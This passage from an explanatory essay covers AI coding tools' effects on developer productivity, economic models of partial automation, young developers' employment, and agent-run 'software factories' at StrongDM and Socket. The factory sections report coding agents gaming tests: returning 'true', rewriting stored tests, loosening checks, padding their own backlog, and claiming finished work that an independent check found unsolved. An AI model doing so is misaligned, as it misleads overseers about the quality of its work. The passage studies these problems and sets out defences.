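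In the first month, adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%. Both increases lasted. Most of the increase in warnings came from the projects growing larger. Even after He and colleagues allowed for size and pace of development, code in the adopting projects was about 9% more complex.

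Complexity later slowed the projects down. In He and colleagues' model, doubling a project's complexity cut the lines added in the following month by about 65%. But complexity would have had to triple, or warnings increase fivefold, to cancel Cursor's whole benefit, and the actual increases were much smaller. He and colleagues think the projects also slowed because many developers tried Cursor on tasks that suited it, such as quick prototypes, then became frustrated with harder ones and stopped using it. Projects kept some of their extra speed in months when developers were still adjusting Cursor's settings file.

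The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors. METR expected AI to do well in such settings, and at first it did. The gain may have faded partly because young projects soon finish their boilerplate and have proportionately more unique work left, but He and colleagues did not measure this.

Gains lasted longer at Microsoft. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of its engineers between January and April 2026, as the company introduced two command-line agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase persisted for all four months. These engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from that tool. But the agents were not assigned at random, and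 the researchers note that the number of merged pull requests is not the same as the value they deliver.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked software through to release, using records of about 300 million pieces of work from 718 companies up to March 2026, including code, meetings and teams' task lists. After a company adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, almost exactly Microsoft's figure. But the number of tasks that teams finished and released rose only slightly, and the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out an increase above 12%. The gain does not seem to have gone into bigger tasks, because the estimated time per task did not change. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back more changes for revision.

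### Where the differences come from

The tools, the work and the measure all change from one study to the next.

| Study | AI tools | Work | What the researchers measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2022, suggestions while typing | one standard exercise | time | 56% less |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–23, suggestions while typing | everyday company work | pull requests | 26% more |
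| METR's first trial | early 2025, agent in an editor | own tasks in large, familiar projects | time | 19% more |
| Becker and colleagues | late 2025, agents | own tasks in more varied projects | time | 18% less for returning developers, 4% less for new ones |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | early 2026, agents | everyday company work | merged pull requests | 24% more |
| Chen and Stratton | agents, up to March 2026 | everyday company work | finished tasks | no clear change, at most 12% more |

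The choice of measure has the clearest effect, because Chen and Stratton got different answers from the same companies. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but the same data are consistent with a rise of at most 12% in finished tasks. Comparing a 26% rise in pull requests with a 19% increase in time is therefore partly a comparison of different measures. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study uses five.

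Better models cannot explain the largest contrast in the table, because Peng's participants had the weakest tools and saved the most time, while METR's sixteen developers had much stronger tools and lost time. But newer models probably do explain much of the change since early 2025. The developers who returned to METR's trial went from losing time with AI to saving it, even though the tasks where AI looked most likely to help were dropping out of the trial. The 2026 pilot also found a large gap between two models released within the same year. Newer models may make less difference in everyday work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports the result in its title, and also criticises earlier comparisons of coding agents for not separating the effects of the model, the tool and the people using it.

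The effects of familiarity and project size are hard to separate, since METR's first trial had only experts working in large projects. But less experienced developers in Cui's study gained more than their colleagues, and METR's experts lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, which suggests that familiarity matters apart from project size.

The big saving on the web server and the smaller savings on complex tasks support the idea that the difference between routine and unique work matters, but those exercises also lacked a large existing program and any unwritten history. One explanation that fits most of the results is that AI saves the most time when a task needs knowledge that is common in public code but new to the developer, as it was for the developer who had not used Git hooks before. A maintainer who has fixed the same kind of fault fifty times would gain little from the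 model's knowledge, and if the fix depends on something nobody wrote down, the model may get it wrong. This explanation was proposed after the fact, and no trial has tested it.

### An experiment that could separate them

The test would have to vary these things on purpose. Researchers could choose several pairs, each with one small and one large project, and write tasks for each project. Before anyone starts, independent judges would grade every task for precedent, by searching public code for similar solutions, and for how easily someone can check the result. In the clinic's system, a new reminder screen would score high on precedent and the rule for moving appointments would score low. Each developer would then do some tasks in a project they maintain and some in a project another participant maintains. The researchers would randomly choose which AI model each developer uses for each task.

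Experiments should time each task until a reviewer who doesn't know which model the developer used accepts the work. Some months later, other developers should change the same code again, so that each tool's results include the effect of any added complexity like that found by He and colleagues.

Few developers will now agree to join a group that works without AI. METR has suggested shorter, more intense trials, possibly with better pay, and fixed tasks, so that developers can't hold back the ones they dislike. It is easier to recruit for a trial that compares an older model with a newer one, as METR's pilot did. Such a trial can't measure the total benefit of AI, but it can show whether better models speed up routine tasks more than unique ones, which bears more directly on the claim that routine software work is factory production.

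Cost is the main obstacle to comparing AI's effect on routine tasks with its effect on unique ones. METR's 246 tasks produced a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. Researchers would have to split the tasks in half and subtract one estimate from the other, which roughly doubles the uncertainty. Returning to the original width would take four times as many tasks, or 984. At about two hours each and METR's original rate of $150 an hour, developer pay alone would be about $295,000, and the experiment would still miss most differences smaller than about 20 points.

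## 1993 to 2026: economic models of the tasks left over

The trials measured how long developers took, but not what they did with the hours they saved. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested an answer at a company event on financial services. If AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei said, then "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". That tenth would grow to fill the day, and people would get far more done. A year earlier Amodei had said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented the new remarks as a change of narrative. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether the warning still stood, Amodei answered "I'm still pretty concerned", according to telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning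 AI will wipe millions*.

The remark and the warning can both be right. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans describes a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. The lawyer may spend the time understanding clients better, and lower prices may bring in more of them. Or there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers to do it. The clinic's developers face the same uncertainty if machines take over 800 of their 1,000 hours. They could use the time to get the clinic's rules right or to build systems for other clinics, or they could no longer be needed.

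### Qualities that multiply

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because of one faulty seal, called an O-ring. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory after it in 1993. In O-ring production, the qualities of all the tasks multiply:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q ranges from 0 (a failure that ruins the product) to 1 (perfect work). If a worker does each of a job's ten tasks at q = 0.99, the product keeps about 90% of its full value (0.99¹⁰). At q = 0.9, it keeps about 35%.

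Many studies of AI and jobs count the share of a job's tasks that AI could do. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that this assumes automating one task has no effect on the others. The assumption fails for a programmer, because code that only partly works isn't acceptable. When the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, improving one task raises the reward for improving the rest. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the economist David Autor wrote more generally that when people or machines get better at some tasks, the others nearly always become worth more.

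Kremer's theory gives some support to both sides of the software dispute. It multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so the system's value can't be divided into shares, such as 80% for the clinic's rule for urgent cases and 5% for the login page. If either one fails, the clinic loses the system's whole value. But once the login page works perfectly, further work on it adds nothing. Only improving the tasks that still fall short, the bottleneck tasks, can make the system more valuable.

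### Five tasks and five hours

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add machines and a limited working day to Kremer's theory. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks and does each one at a quality of a times the hours spent on it. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ for a fixed price r. Without machines, the worker does best by splitting the time evenly, and output is (a × h/n)ⁿ. If machines do k of the tasks, the worker has more time for each of the others, and output becomes

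θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Gans and Goldfarb call this extra attention to the remaining tasks "focus". Unlike Kremer's qualities, theirs can rise above 1.

In a small example, a worker has five hours for five tasks, the quality of each task done by hand equals the hours spent on it, and q is the quality of the machine's work. If the worker does all five, each task gets one hour and output is 1. If a machine takes one task, the worker has 1.25 hours for each of the other four, and output is q × 1.25⁴, or 2.44q. The last column assumes the machine costs 1.7 units of output per task.

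| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | This step raises output only if q exceeds | Output when q = 1 | Output when q = 1, after machine costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.41 | 2.44 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.53 | 4.63 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.74 | 6.25 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 5 | −1.80 |
| 5 | none | 5 | 1 | −7.50 |

Even if the machine does the first task at half the worker's quality, output rises from 1 to 1.22, because the other four tasks all improve. Later tasks need a better machine, because the worker has more time for each and does it better. When two tasks remain, the worker spends 2.5 hours on each, at a quality of 2.5. Handing one to the machine doubles the quality of the other, so the machine needs a quality of at least 1.25, half the worker's, to keep output from falling. With q at 1, handing over this fourth task lowers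 output from 6.25 to 5.

When automation costs money, it matters whether a firm automates one task at a time or several together. At a price of 1.7 per task, automating one task leaves the firm with 0.74 instead of 1, while automating two leaves it with 1.23. The same pattern holds at any price between about 1.44 and 1.81. In that range, a firm that tried the machine on one task at a time would reject it and never discover the gain. Gans and Goldfarb show more generally that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles, and that adoption can jump even when the machines improve gradually.

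They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. This is a version of Amodei's remark, and the example shows how long it can remain true. If machine costs are ignored, a firm whose machines have a quality q between 1.25 and 5 produces the most by leaving one task to the worker. Output is then 5q⁴ with the worker and q⁵ without, so the worker adds q⁴ × (5 − q). This is 48 when q is 2, 162 when it is 3 and 256 when it is 4, but it falls to 205 at 4.5 and to zero at 5, when the machine does the last task as well as a person who spends the whole day on it.

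A commenter on Imas's essay drew the same lesson for office workers, who would become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not." Imas gives a further reason to expect a sudden end. Suppose automating any task costs a firm $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks to do, the firm still pays the wage, but if the task is the worker's last, automating it saves the whole wage. Firms therefore have the strongest incentive to automate the last task. So although the last tenth of a developer's work is worth a great deal this year, the developer may not still be doing it in a few years.

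### What an extra hour is worth

The weakest assumption in the example is that more hours always make the remaining work better. The clinic's developers spent 50 hours on the rule for moving appointments. Another 50 might uncover cases the receptionists forgot to mention, but another 500 would not make the rule ten times as good.

If quality instead stops improving after the first hour, and the machine also works at a quality of 1, each product is worth the same whoever does the tasks, and automation only lets the worker finish sooner. With one, two, three or four tasks automated, the worker can make 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 or 5 products in the time that one used to take. The ceiling formula gives the same figures when the routine share takes no time. The formula and the O-ring model therefore describe two uses of the same free hours, making more products or making a better one.

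Real work probably lies somewhere between them. If quality grows with the square root of the hours, and q is still 1, output is 1.56, 2.15, 2.5 and 2.24 with one, two, three and four tasks automated. All four are better than doing everything by hand, but a machine that costs 1.7 per task would never pay for itself. The gain from automation depends on how quickly the returns to attention diminish, and Gans lists measures of the quality of the remaining tasks among the data that researchers still need.

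Free hours may also go to neither use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported figures from Anthropic, where agents do much of the work. When a session with Claude stalled, the agent was waiting for a person 80% of the time. The median employee there spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. Some of those meetings may be the unique work that the optimists have in mind, such as deciding what to build, while others may only coordinate more output. Supervising agents is a new task outside the model's original five, and it takes hours that the model assigns to those five.

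### Implementation and judgement

The O-ring model treats all tasks alike, but the software dispute is about a difference in kind between tasks. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) comes closer to that dispute by separating three skills. Implementation skill is the ability to turn effort into results, as in writing a reminder screen. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice something worth improving, for example that receptionists keep phoning patients who have already cancelled. Payoff judgement is the ability to know the right action in a given situation, such as whether to give a feverish infant an appointment meant for a vaccination.

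In their simplest model, a worker improves a product in rounds. In each round the worker notices an opportunity with probability γ, and each opportunity brings a net benefit M. The process ends the first time the worker notices nothing. The expected total is

V = γM / (1 − γ)

A developer who notices something half the time can expect a total of M, while one who does so nine times out of ten can expect 9M. A tool that makes implementation easier raises M for both. If it doubles M, the first gains M and the second gains 9M. Opportunity judgement therefore always becomes more valuable when tools improve. Payoff judgement usually does too, unless the tool leads people to cut their own effort so far that the result gets worse.

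The model can also explain why less experienced developers gained more from Copilot in the company trials, since a tool that replaces implementation skill most helps those who lack it. Agrawal and colleagues expect inequality between workers to fall at first for this reason, then perhaps to rise again as differences in judgement matter more.

The model offers less support than it seems to for the claim that coding was never the hard part. Agrawal and colleagues assume that tools replace implementation skill, and in the simple version γ is the same with and without the tool. They also note that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement. So judgement becomes more valuable as long as people supply it, but nothing in the model prevents machines from supplying it too.

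Firms may even give machines work that people do better, such as a decision that falls among routine steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over an unbroken run, called a chain. They show that it can be cheapest to give AI a step that people do better, because leaving it out would break the chain. Breaking it is probably costly because someone has to brief the agent and check its work at every handover. For example, the clinic's system might check an insurer's referral rule between saving a booking and sending a reminder. If an agent writes the code for those two steps, the developers may let it write the rule too, even though they would have done it better. In the paper's data, AI was more likely to carry out a step when it also carried out the neighbouring ones.

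### Who can do what remains

Automation also changes who is qualified for a job. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise*, assume that every worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that aren't automated. Automating the tasks that need the least expertise makes the remaining job harder, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. If the expert tasks are automated instead, more people can do the job, which raises employment and lowers pay.

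They illustrate this with two occupations that computers changed greatly. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, but still counted stock and filled shelves.

| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
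| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. To avoid judging by hand how much expertise each task needs, they measured the rarity of the words in its description, reasoning that specialised work needs specialised vocabulary. They accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because the economy needed only so much accounting, a possibility they rule out in their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price.

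Under their framework, the two slogans imply opposite forecasts for software jobs. If code was never the hard part, AI removes the inexpert work, and there should be fewer, better-paid developers. If Rašić is right that coding was a hard and scarce skill, AI removes expert work, so more people should be able to make software and pay should fall. Both could happen, but in different jobs. Someone who adapts websites for small shops may lose the expert part of the work, while someone who designs a hospital's records system may lose only the task of typing code.

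Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, studied what happens to workers who keep the tasks left after automation. They start with nineteenth-century American weavers, mostly young women who tended looms for coarse cotton. The looms did the weaving, but the weavers still replaced empty bobbins, straightened the cloth and repaired broken threads, often while the loom stood still. Over the century, the labour needed for a yard of cloth fell by 98%, and better work by the weavers accounts for about a quarter of the fall. As inventors automated more of these tasks, each weaver tended more looms, so skill at the remaining tasks mattered more, and real pay rose substantially. New weavers took about a year on the job to reach full speed, quadrupling their hourly output.

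Bessen and colleagues studied job advertisements from firms that had suddenly begun to hire many more software developers, which they took as a sign of heavy investment in the firms' own systems. Afterwards, these firms asked for more skills of every kind, both in jobs that required a degree and in jobs that did not, and offered most groups higher pay. The study also found signs that machines had displaced manual workers. The paper concedes that firms that invest heavily in software are not typical, and the advertisements predate generative AI. The evidence also concerns the people who used the new software, at a time when the developers who wrote it were in short supply.

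### Cheaper software and more of it

Even if each remaining developer becomes more valuable, the number of jobs depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten a day and customers still want about ten in total, nine workers lose their jobs. If customers want 200 at the lower price, the firm hires ten more. Economists measure this response as elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price. Total work grows if elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Growth of this kind is often called Jevons' paradox, after the observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal.

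Suppose tools do all routine work ten times faster. A project like the clinic's then takes 280 hours instead of 1,000, and if the price falls in proportion, it costs 28% of what it did. With a price elasticity of 0.5, customers order 1.9 times as many projects, but developers' total hours fall to 53% of what they were. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers order 6.7 times as many, and total hours grow by 89%. The calculation leaves out the cost of the AI.

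No one knows the elasticity of demand for software, and it may differ greatly between customers. Engineers often give agents work that they would otherwise have put off, which may be a sign of a lot of unmet demand. But this may also be work that nobody would pay much for.

Cheaper routine work can also make a project worth doing even if it contains hardly anything unique. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tennis club wants members to book courts online and would pay up to $5,000 for a system that fits its odd membership rules. By hand, the system takes 300 hours, of which 290 are routine. At $100 an hour it costs $30,000, so the club goes on using a paper diary. If tools do the routine part ten times faster, that part takes 29 hours, the unique part still takes 10, and the system costs $3,900. The club then orders it and gains $1,100.

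This weakens the claim that the value of software lies only in its unique part. The club may not have wanted the system without its own membership rules, but it always had those rules, and putting them in software was worth nothing to the club until the rest of the system became affordable. The claim is stronger for sellers. When every developer can build the tennis club's system for $3,900, competition keeps the price near that cost, and most of the benefit goes to the club. A developer who wants to earn more has to offer something the others can't, which is close to Loy's view that lasting gains come from solving new problems.

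### Developers by age

The best early data on jobs come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP's records to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, with others. After allowing for firm-wide changes, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the highly exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the others. Employment of experienced workers had stayed stable.

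The gap has since grown. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put it at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier by the same measure. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three, a relative decline of 19%. Firms mostly cut employment by hiring fewer young people, and seldom by dismissing more. Base pay hardly changed, though the figures leave out bonuses and shares.

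For software developers alone, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest ones in the next-youngest groups and growth among everyone older. In October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a 20% fall in young developers' employment and a 15% rise in US listings for software jobs, with senior and AI-related roles leading the recovery. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, found that software developers as a whole made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, with average pay slightly higher at about $148,000. Those figures cover little of the period since agents became much better in late 2025.

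We don't yet know how much of this was caused by AI. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment had grown 19% more slowly in the most exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation with a college education cut the gap to 10%, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cut it to 9%. About half the gap may therefore come from something that affects young graduates in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the divergence began before AI tools were widely used, and that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

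Other researchers disagree about the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reviews several of their studies. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar age patterns in Denmark, but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. But Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI, and that those tasks were disappearing from advertisements for junior jobs.

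Studies of unemployment have found even less. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no material rise in US unemployment from AI. Neither finding contradicts the payroll data, since a young person who can't get a developer job may take a different one.

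If AI had mainly removed the expert part of software work, beginners should have found it easier to get in, but they have found it harder. The fall in junior jobs looks more like what happened to Autor and Thompson's accounting clerks, when machines took the easier tasks and employers wanted people who could do the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a related split across the economy. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice. Written procedures describe much of what this dispute calls routine work, and the knowledge that comes only from practice resembles the knowledge Naur described.

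Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% over 38 years, and in the O-ring model, income can also rise for people who keep the bottleneck tasks. But base pay has barely moved so far in the payroll data, perhaps because pay adjusts slowly or because employers can find enough experienced developers at current pay.

None of these models includes the years it takes to become experienced. The clinic's senior developer probably learned how clinics work by building login pages and patient records for several of them. If firms stop hiring beginners because machines now do that work, today's experienced developers may gain, but the firms will later have fewer people who can do the unique part. The payroll data can't show this yet, because everyone who was in the affected group in 2022 is still under 30.

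The payroll sample follows the same 25,000 firms for five years, so it also leaves out any that opened or closed in that time. It would exclude a company that two developers founded in 2025 to sell booking systems written by agents, as well as an older software firm that the new company drove out of business.

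## 2026: factories run by coding agents

StrongDM, a security software company, doesn't allow people to write or review the code in its software factory. McCarthy (2026) published these two rules in February in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, with a rule of thumb that a factory spending less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer has room for improvement. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, had started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. According to StrongDM's *Factory*, people work only on specifying what the software should do and correcting the system that produces it.

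### Scenarios in place of review

The agents made little progress until the team added tests, but ordinary tests were too easy to get around. An agent can pass a narrow test with a program that always returns "true". If the team stores the test with the code, an agent can also rewrite the test to match the code.

StrongDM therefore checks its software against scenarios. Each scenario describes something a user wants to do, from beginning to end, and the team often keeps it outside the code that the agents work on. McCarthy compares this to a holdout set, the examples that researchers keep back when they train a model so that they can test it on material it hasn't seen. A language model then judges whether the software did what the user wanted. Much of StrongDM's software has AI agents inside it and doesn't behave identically every time, so the team measures a proportion, which it calls satisfaction:

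satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs of all scenarios

In one of the clinic's scenarios, a parent might phone at 9:50 about a feverish infant. The receptionist finds a ten o'clock appointment, and the patient who had it gets a message with a new time. Suppose the clinic has 40 scenarios and runs each one 25 times. If the judge accepts 975 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97.5%. The 25 failures may be spread across many scenarios, or they may all come from the feverish infant scenario, in which case the rule for urgent cases never works. The clinic would therefore need the result for each scenario as well as the average.

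StrongDM's software manages people's access to other companies' services, so the scenarios need those services too. The team had agents build working imitations of Slack, Google Docs and four others, mostly from the services' public documentation. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations without hitting usage limits, and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. McCarthy points out that such copies were always possible but too expensive for anyone to propose. Building them is routine work because the documentation already describes the result, and StrongDM uses this cheap work to make its other work easier to check.

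### Willison's question

Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests, which he considers perhaps the most consequential question in software development. Two months earlier, in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025) had criticised developers who hand colleagues huge untested changes and expect the reviewers to find the faults. StrongDM has no reviewers but uses scenarios, which Willison likens to an outside team of testers, an expensive but very effective way to ensure quality.

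Scenarios answer part of the question, because an agent can't shape its code to fit a check that it can't see. But AI still does much of the checking, since a language model judges the runs and agents built the imitations of services such as Slack. If the imitation of Slack accepts a message that the real Slack rejects, the product can fail even though every scenario passes. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, dealt with this by requiring them to work with the most popular public programming libraries for each service, which gave the team a standard from outside its factory.

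The scenarios also cover only what somebody thought to include. If nobody at the clinic mentions the insurer that refuses to pay without a referral, the software can satisfy every scenario and still book appointments that the insurer won't cover. A person reading the code might miss that too, because the problem is in the specification.

McCarthy gives no fault rates and no comparison with reviewed code, so the evidence that the method works is the team's word, as it was at System Development Corporation in the 1970s. Outsiders can inspect some of the products. One is a system for storing agents' conversation histories, with about 32,000 lines of code. Another is the coding agent that runs the factory, which StrongDM released as three documents with no code. Users are supposed to have their own agent build the program from these documents. By Reeves's test, the documents are the design if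 the agent has nothing important left to decide.

Willison worried about the cost. At $1,000 a day, AI adds about $20,000 a month to the cost of each engineer, and he says the method would interest him far less at that price. He gets by on a $200 monthly subscription, though he doesn't run simulated testers around the clock. The tennis club's system takes a developer about five days, so AI at StrongDM's rate would add $5,000, which is the most the club would pay for the whole system.

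### Light and dark factories

Willison uses Dan Shapiro's term "dark factory" for StrongDM's arrangement, in which no person reads the code before it ships. The name comes from plants where robots work with the lights off, as they have at the Japanese company Fanuc since 2001. Osmani contrasts this with a "light factory", where agents do most of the building but a person reads their output wherever a mistake would be serious.

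Both kinds of factory have the same layout. A queue holds bug reports, requests and ideas. Each agent takes an item from the queue, gathers information, makes a change, checks the result and repeats until some condition is met. Automatic checks run on the finished change. In a light factory, the change then waits for a reviewer.

Review is the bottleneck, because adding agents does not add reviewers. Suppose agents propose 50 changes a day and the reviewers can read 20 carefully. The queue grows by 30 a day. If the company doubles the number of agents, the queue grows by 80 a day and the company still merges 20. To slow the queue's growth, it can hire reviewers, read less carefully, stop reading some changes or propose fewer. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reviewers in large organisations were already short of time before agents arrived.

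An agent's report that it has finished is a poor substitute for a review. Jarmak describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but, according to an independent check, solved the task in only 44% of its attempts.

Removing the reviewer makes a team look much faster, at least at first. Osmani expects problems to come later from what he calls comprehension debt, the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands. He describes how Dex Horthy, a co-founder of HumanLayer, ran a fully automated factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code. It ended in a failure that took painstaking manual debugging to locate. Osmani had a smaller version of the problem himself. He merged a feature an agent had written, and when he came back a few days later to adjust it, he couldn't explain how it worked; Naur would have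 said that nobody had the theory of that feature.

Horthy took the argument further in a June 2026 talk, *Harness Engineering is not Enough*. According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, he argues that no amount of engineering around the models will make dark factories viable, because the problem is in the models themselves. The reason Osmani gives is that developers can train a model on whether tests pass, which takes seconds to check, but finding out whether a design was good takes months or years.

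McCarthy reports the opposite experience. He dates the change to October 2024, when long runs of agent work with a new version of Claude 3.5 began to accumulate correct code instead of errors. Both men are describing their own teams, and neither measures how the code held up. StrongDM had its scenarios and built its software from scratch, and its factory was less than seven months old when McCarthy wrote about it. PostHog says few other companies have publicly described going fully dark.

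Osmani advises deciding separately for each kind of work how closely people should supervise the agents. He would let agents work unsupervised if the check on their work takes little effort, runs often and is hard to fake. His example is a nightly job that fixes one known bad pattern in the code and opens one small pull request. He would keep people reading changes to logins, billing and anything that outside programs rely on. He would also move much of the reviewing earlier, so that a person reads a 200-line plan before the agents build it instead of 2,000 lines of code afterwards.

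Even then, checking takes most of the time. Osmani built a sample factory to add features to a small film application. A search feature that passed every check took 7 minutes. A favourites feature took 56, because the checks rejected it twice and a person had to make a decision partway through.

### Thirty agents at Socket

The most detailed measurements of such a factory come from Socket, a software security company. In *Instant Software Factories*, Jiang and Lysenko (2026) studied two factories that one organisation had set up by hand. The first maintained a command-line tool that applies security patches to the packages other programs depend on. The tool has to work with about twenty package managers, the programs that install these packages.

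About 30 agents worked on it, each starting on a schedule with a standing objective such as finding bugs or speeding up the automatic checks. They coordinated only through GitHub issues (reports of a bug or a job to do), pull requests and reviews. On each run, an agent read what the others had left, did one limited task and stopped.

The operators introduced the agents over the first eleven days of a fifteen-day study. Merged pull requests rose from 2.2 a day to about 35, with a peak of 115 on the ninth day. Agents filed 95% of the 704 new issues. Merged changes closed 450 of the 704 as fixed, half of those within 46 hours. Open issues climbed to 323 as agents found more bugs, then fell to about 140 and stayed there.

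On a sampled day with 69 merges, the AI cost about $1,200, or $17 a merge, not counting the automatic checks. At $150 an hour, the rate METR first paid its developers, a human review costs more than that if it takes longer than about seven minutes.

This was formally a light factory, because a second person approved 534 of the 541 merged pull requests. However, one reviewer approved 502 of them, more than 30 a day, and never asked for a change. Jiang and Lysenko question how effective that review was. On the seventh day, the operators added a queue of automatic checks, which stopped 29 failing changes.

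At least 25 of the 450 fixes, or 5.6%, were wrong. Seventeen broke another case of the same problem and eight left part of it unfixed. The true number may be higher, because this count depends on how hard the bug-hunting agents looked.

### How a factory can overstate its progress

Someone who tests a coding agent on a benchmark fixes the tasks and the checks beforehand, so a better score has to come from better work. In Socket's factory, agents could change both. Jiang and Lysenko write the factory's measured progress at time t as

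R = E(P, B)

where P is the product, B is the backlog of work and E is the set of checks that decides what counts as done. On a benchmark, B and E stay fixed and agents change only P. In a factory, agents can raise R by improving P, but also by adding easy items to B, by loosening E, or by having a change counted before anyone discovers that it is wrong.

People filed only about 35 of the 704 issues in Socket's figures. Even if the factory fixed all 35, agents had raised more than 90% of the issues it fixed. The fixes may still be useful, since an agent that finds a broken installation before a customer does saves the customer trouble. But nobody had decided in advance what each of these agent-raised issues was worth. The fifteenfold rise in merges therefore compares work that people chose with work that agents mostly chose.

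Agents also wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that changed the automatic checks. Jiang and Lysenko classified the changes with two language models, which labeled seven of the agents' pull requests as loosening the checks. In one case agents made the checks faster by moving the slow end-to-end tests to a nightly run, so a fault would show up only after the change had been merged into the product. People reviewed all of these edits, and only the project's maintainer changed the agents' instructions. Jiang and Lysenko found no sign of intentional gaming, but they did not test whether the edits let wrong fixes through.

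Nobody reopened the original issues for any of the 25 wrong fixes, so a manager counting reopened issues would have seen no errors. Agents and others reported 22 of the wrong fixes within a day of the merge, mostly as new issues. The team corrected 14 before the next release, but seven reached users uncorrected.

Jiang and Lysenko recalculate the total to allow for this. Of the 450 fixed issues, 425 reached users in a release. Subtracting the seven known bad ones leaves at most 418, about 7% fewer than the original count. Known errors and delays make little difference to the factory's output. The large uncertainty is how much the agents' own issues were worth.

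They propose to measure progress with checks that agents cannot edit, a principle that StrongDM's hidden scenarios also follow. They would also have the maintainer rate each issue on a scale fixed beforehand, and count a fix only after a delay, such as two weeks. Jiang and Lysenko plan to test whether hidden checks reduce wrong fixes, but wrong fixes are so rare that detecting a halving of their rate would take more than 800 fixes in each group, or about three months of work.

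The rise in merges is also weak evidence of the agents' effect. The agents arrived in stages and the maintainer changed their instructions 16 times during the study, so no single change separates before from after. The cost figure is based on a single day, and the study covers about two weeks in one organisation.

### The second factory

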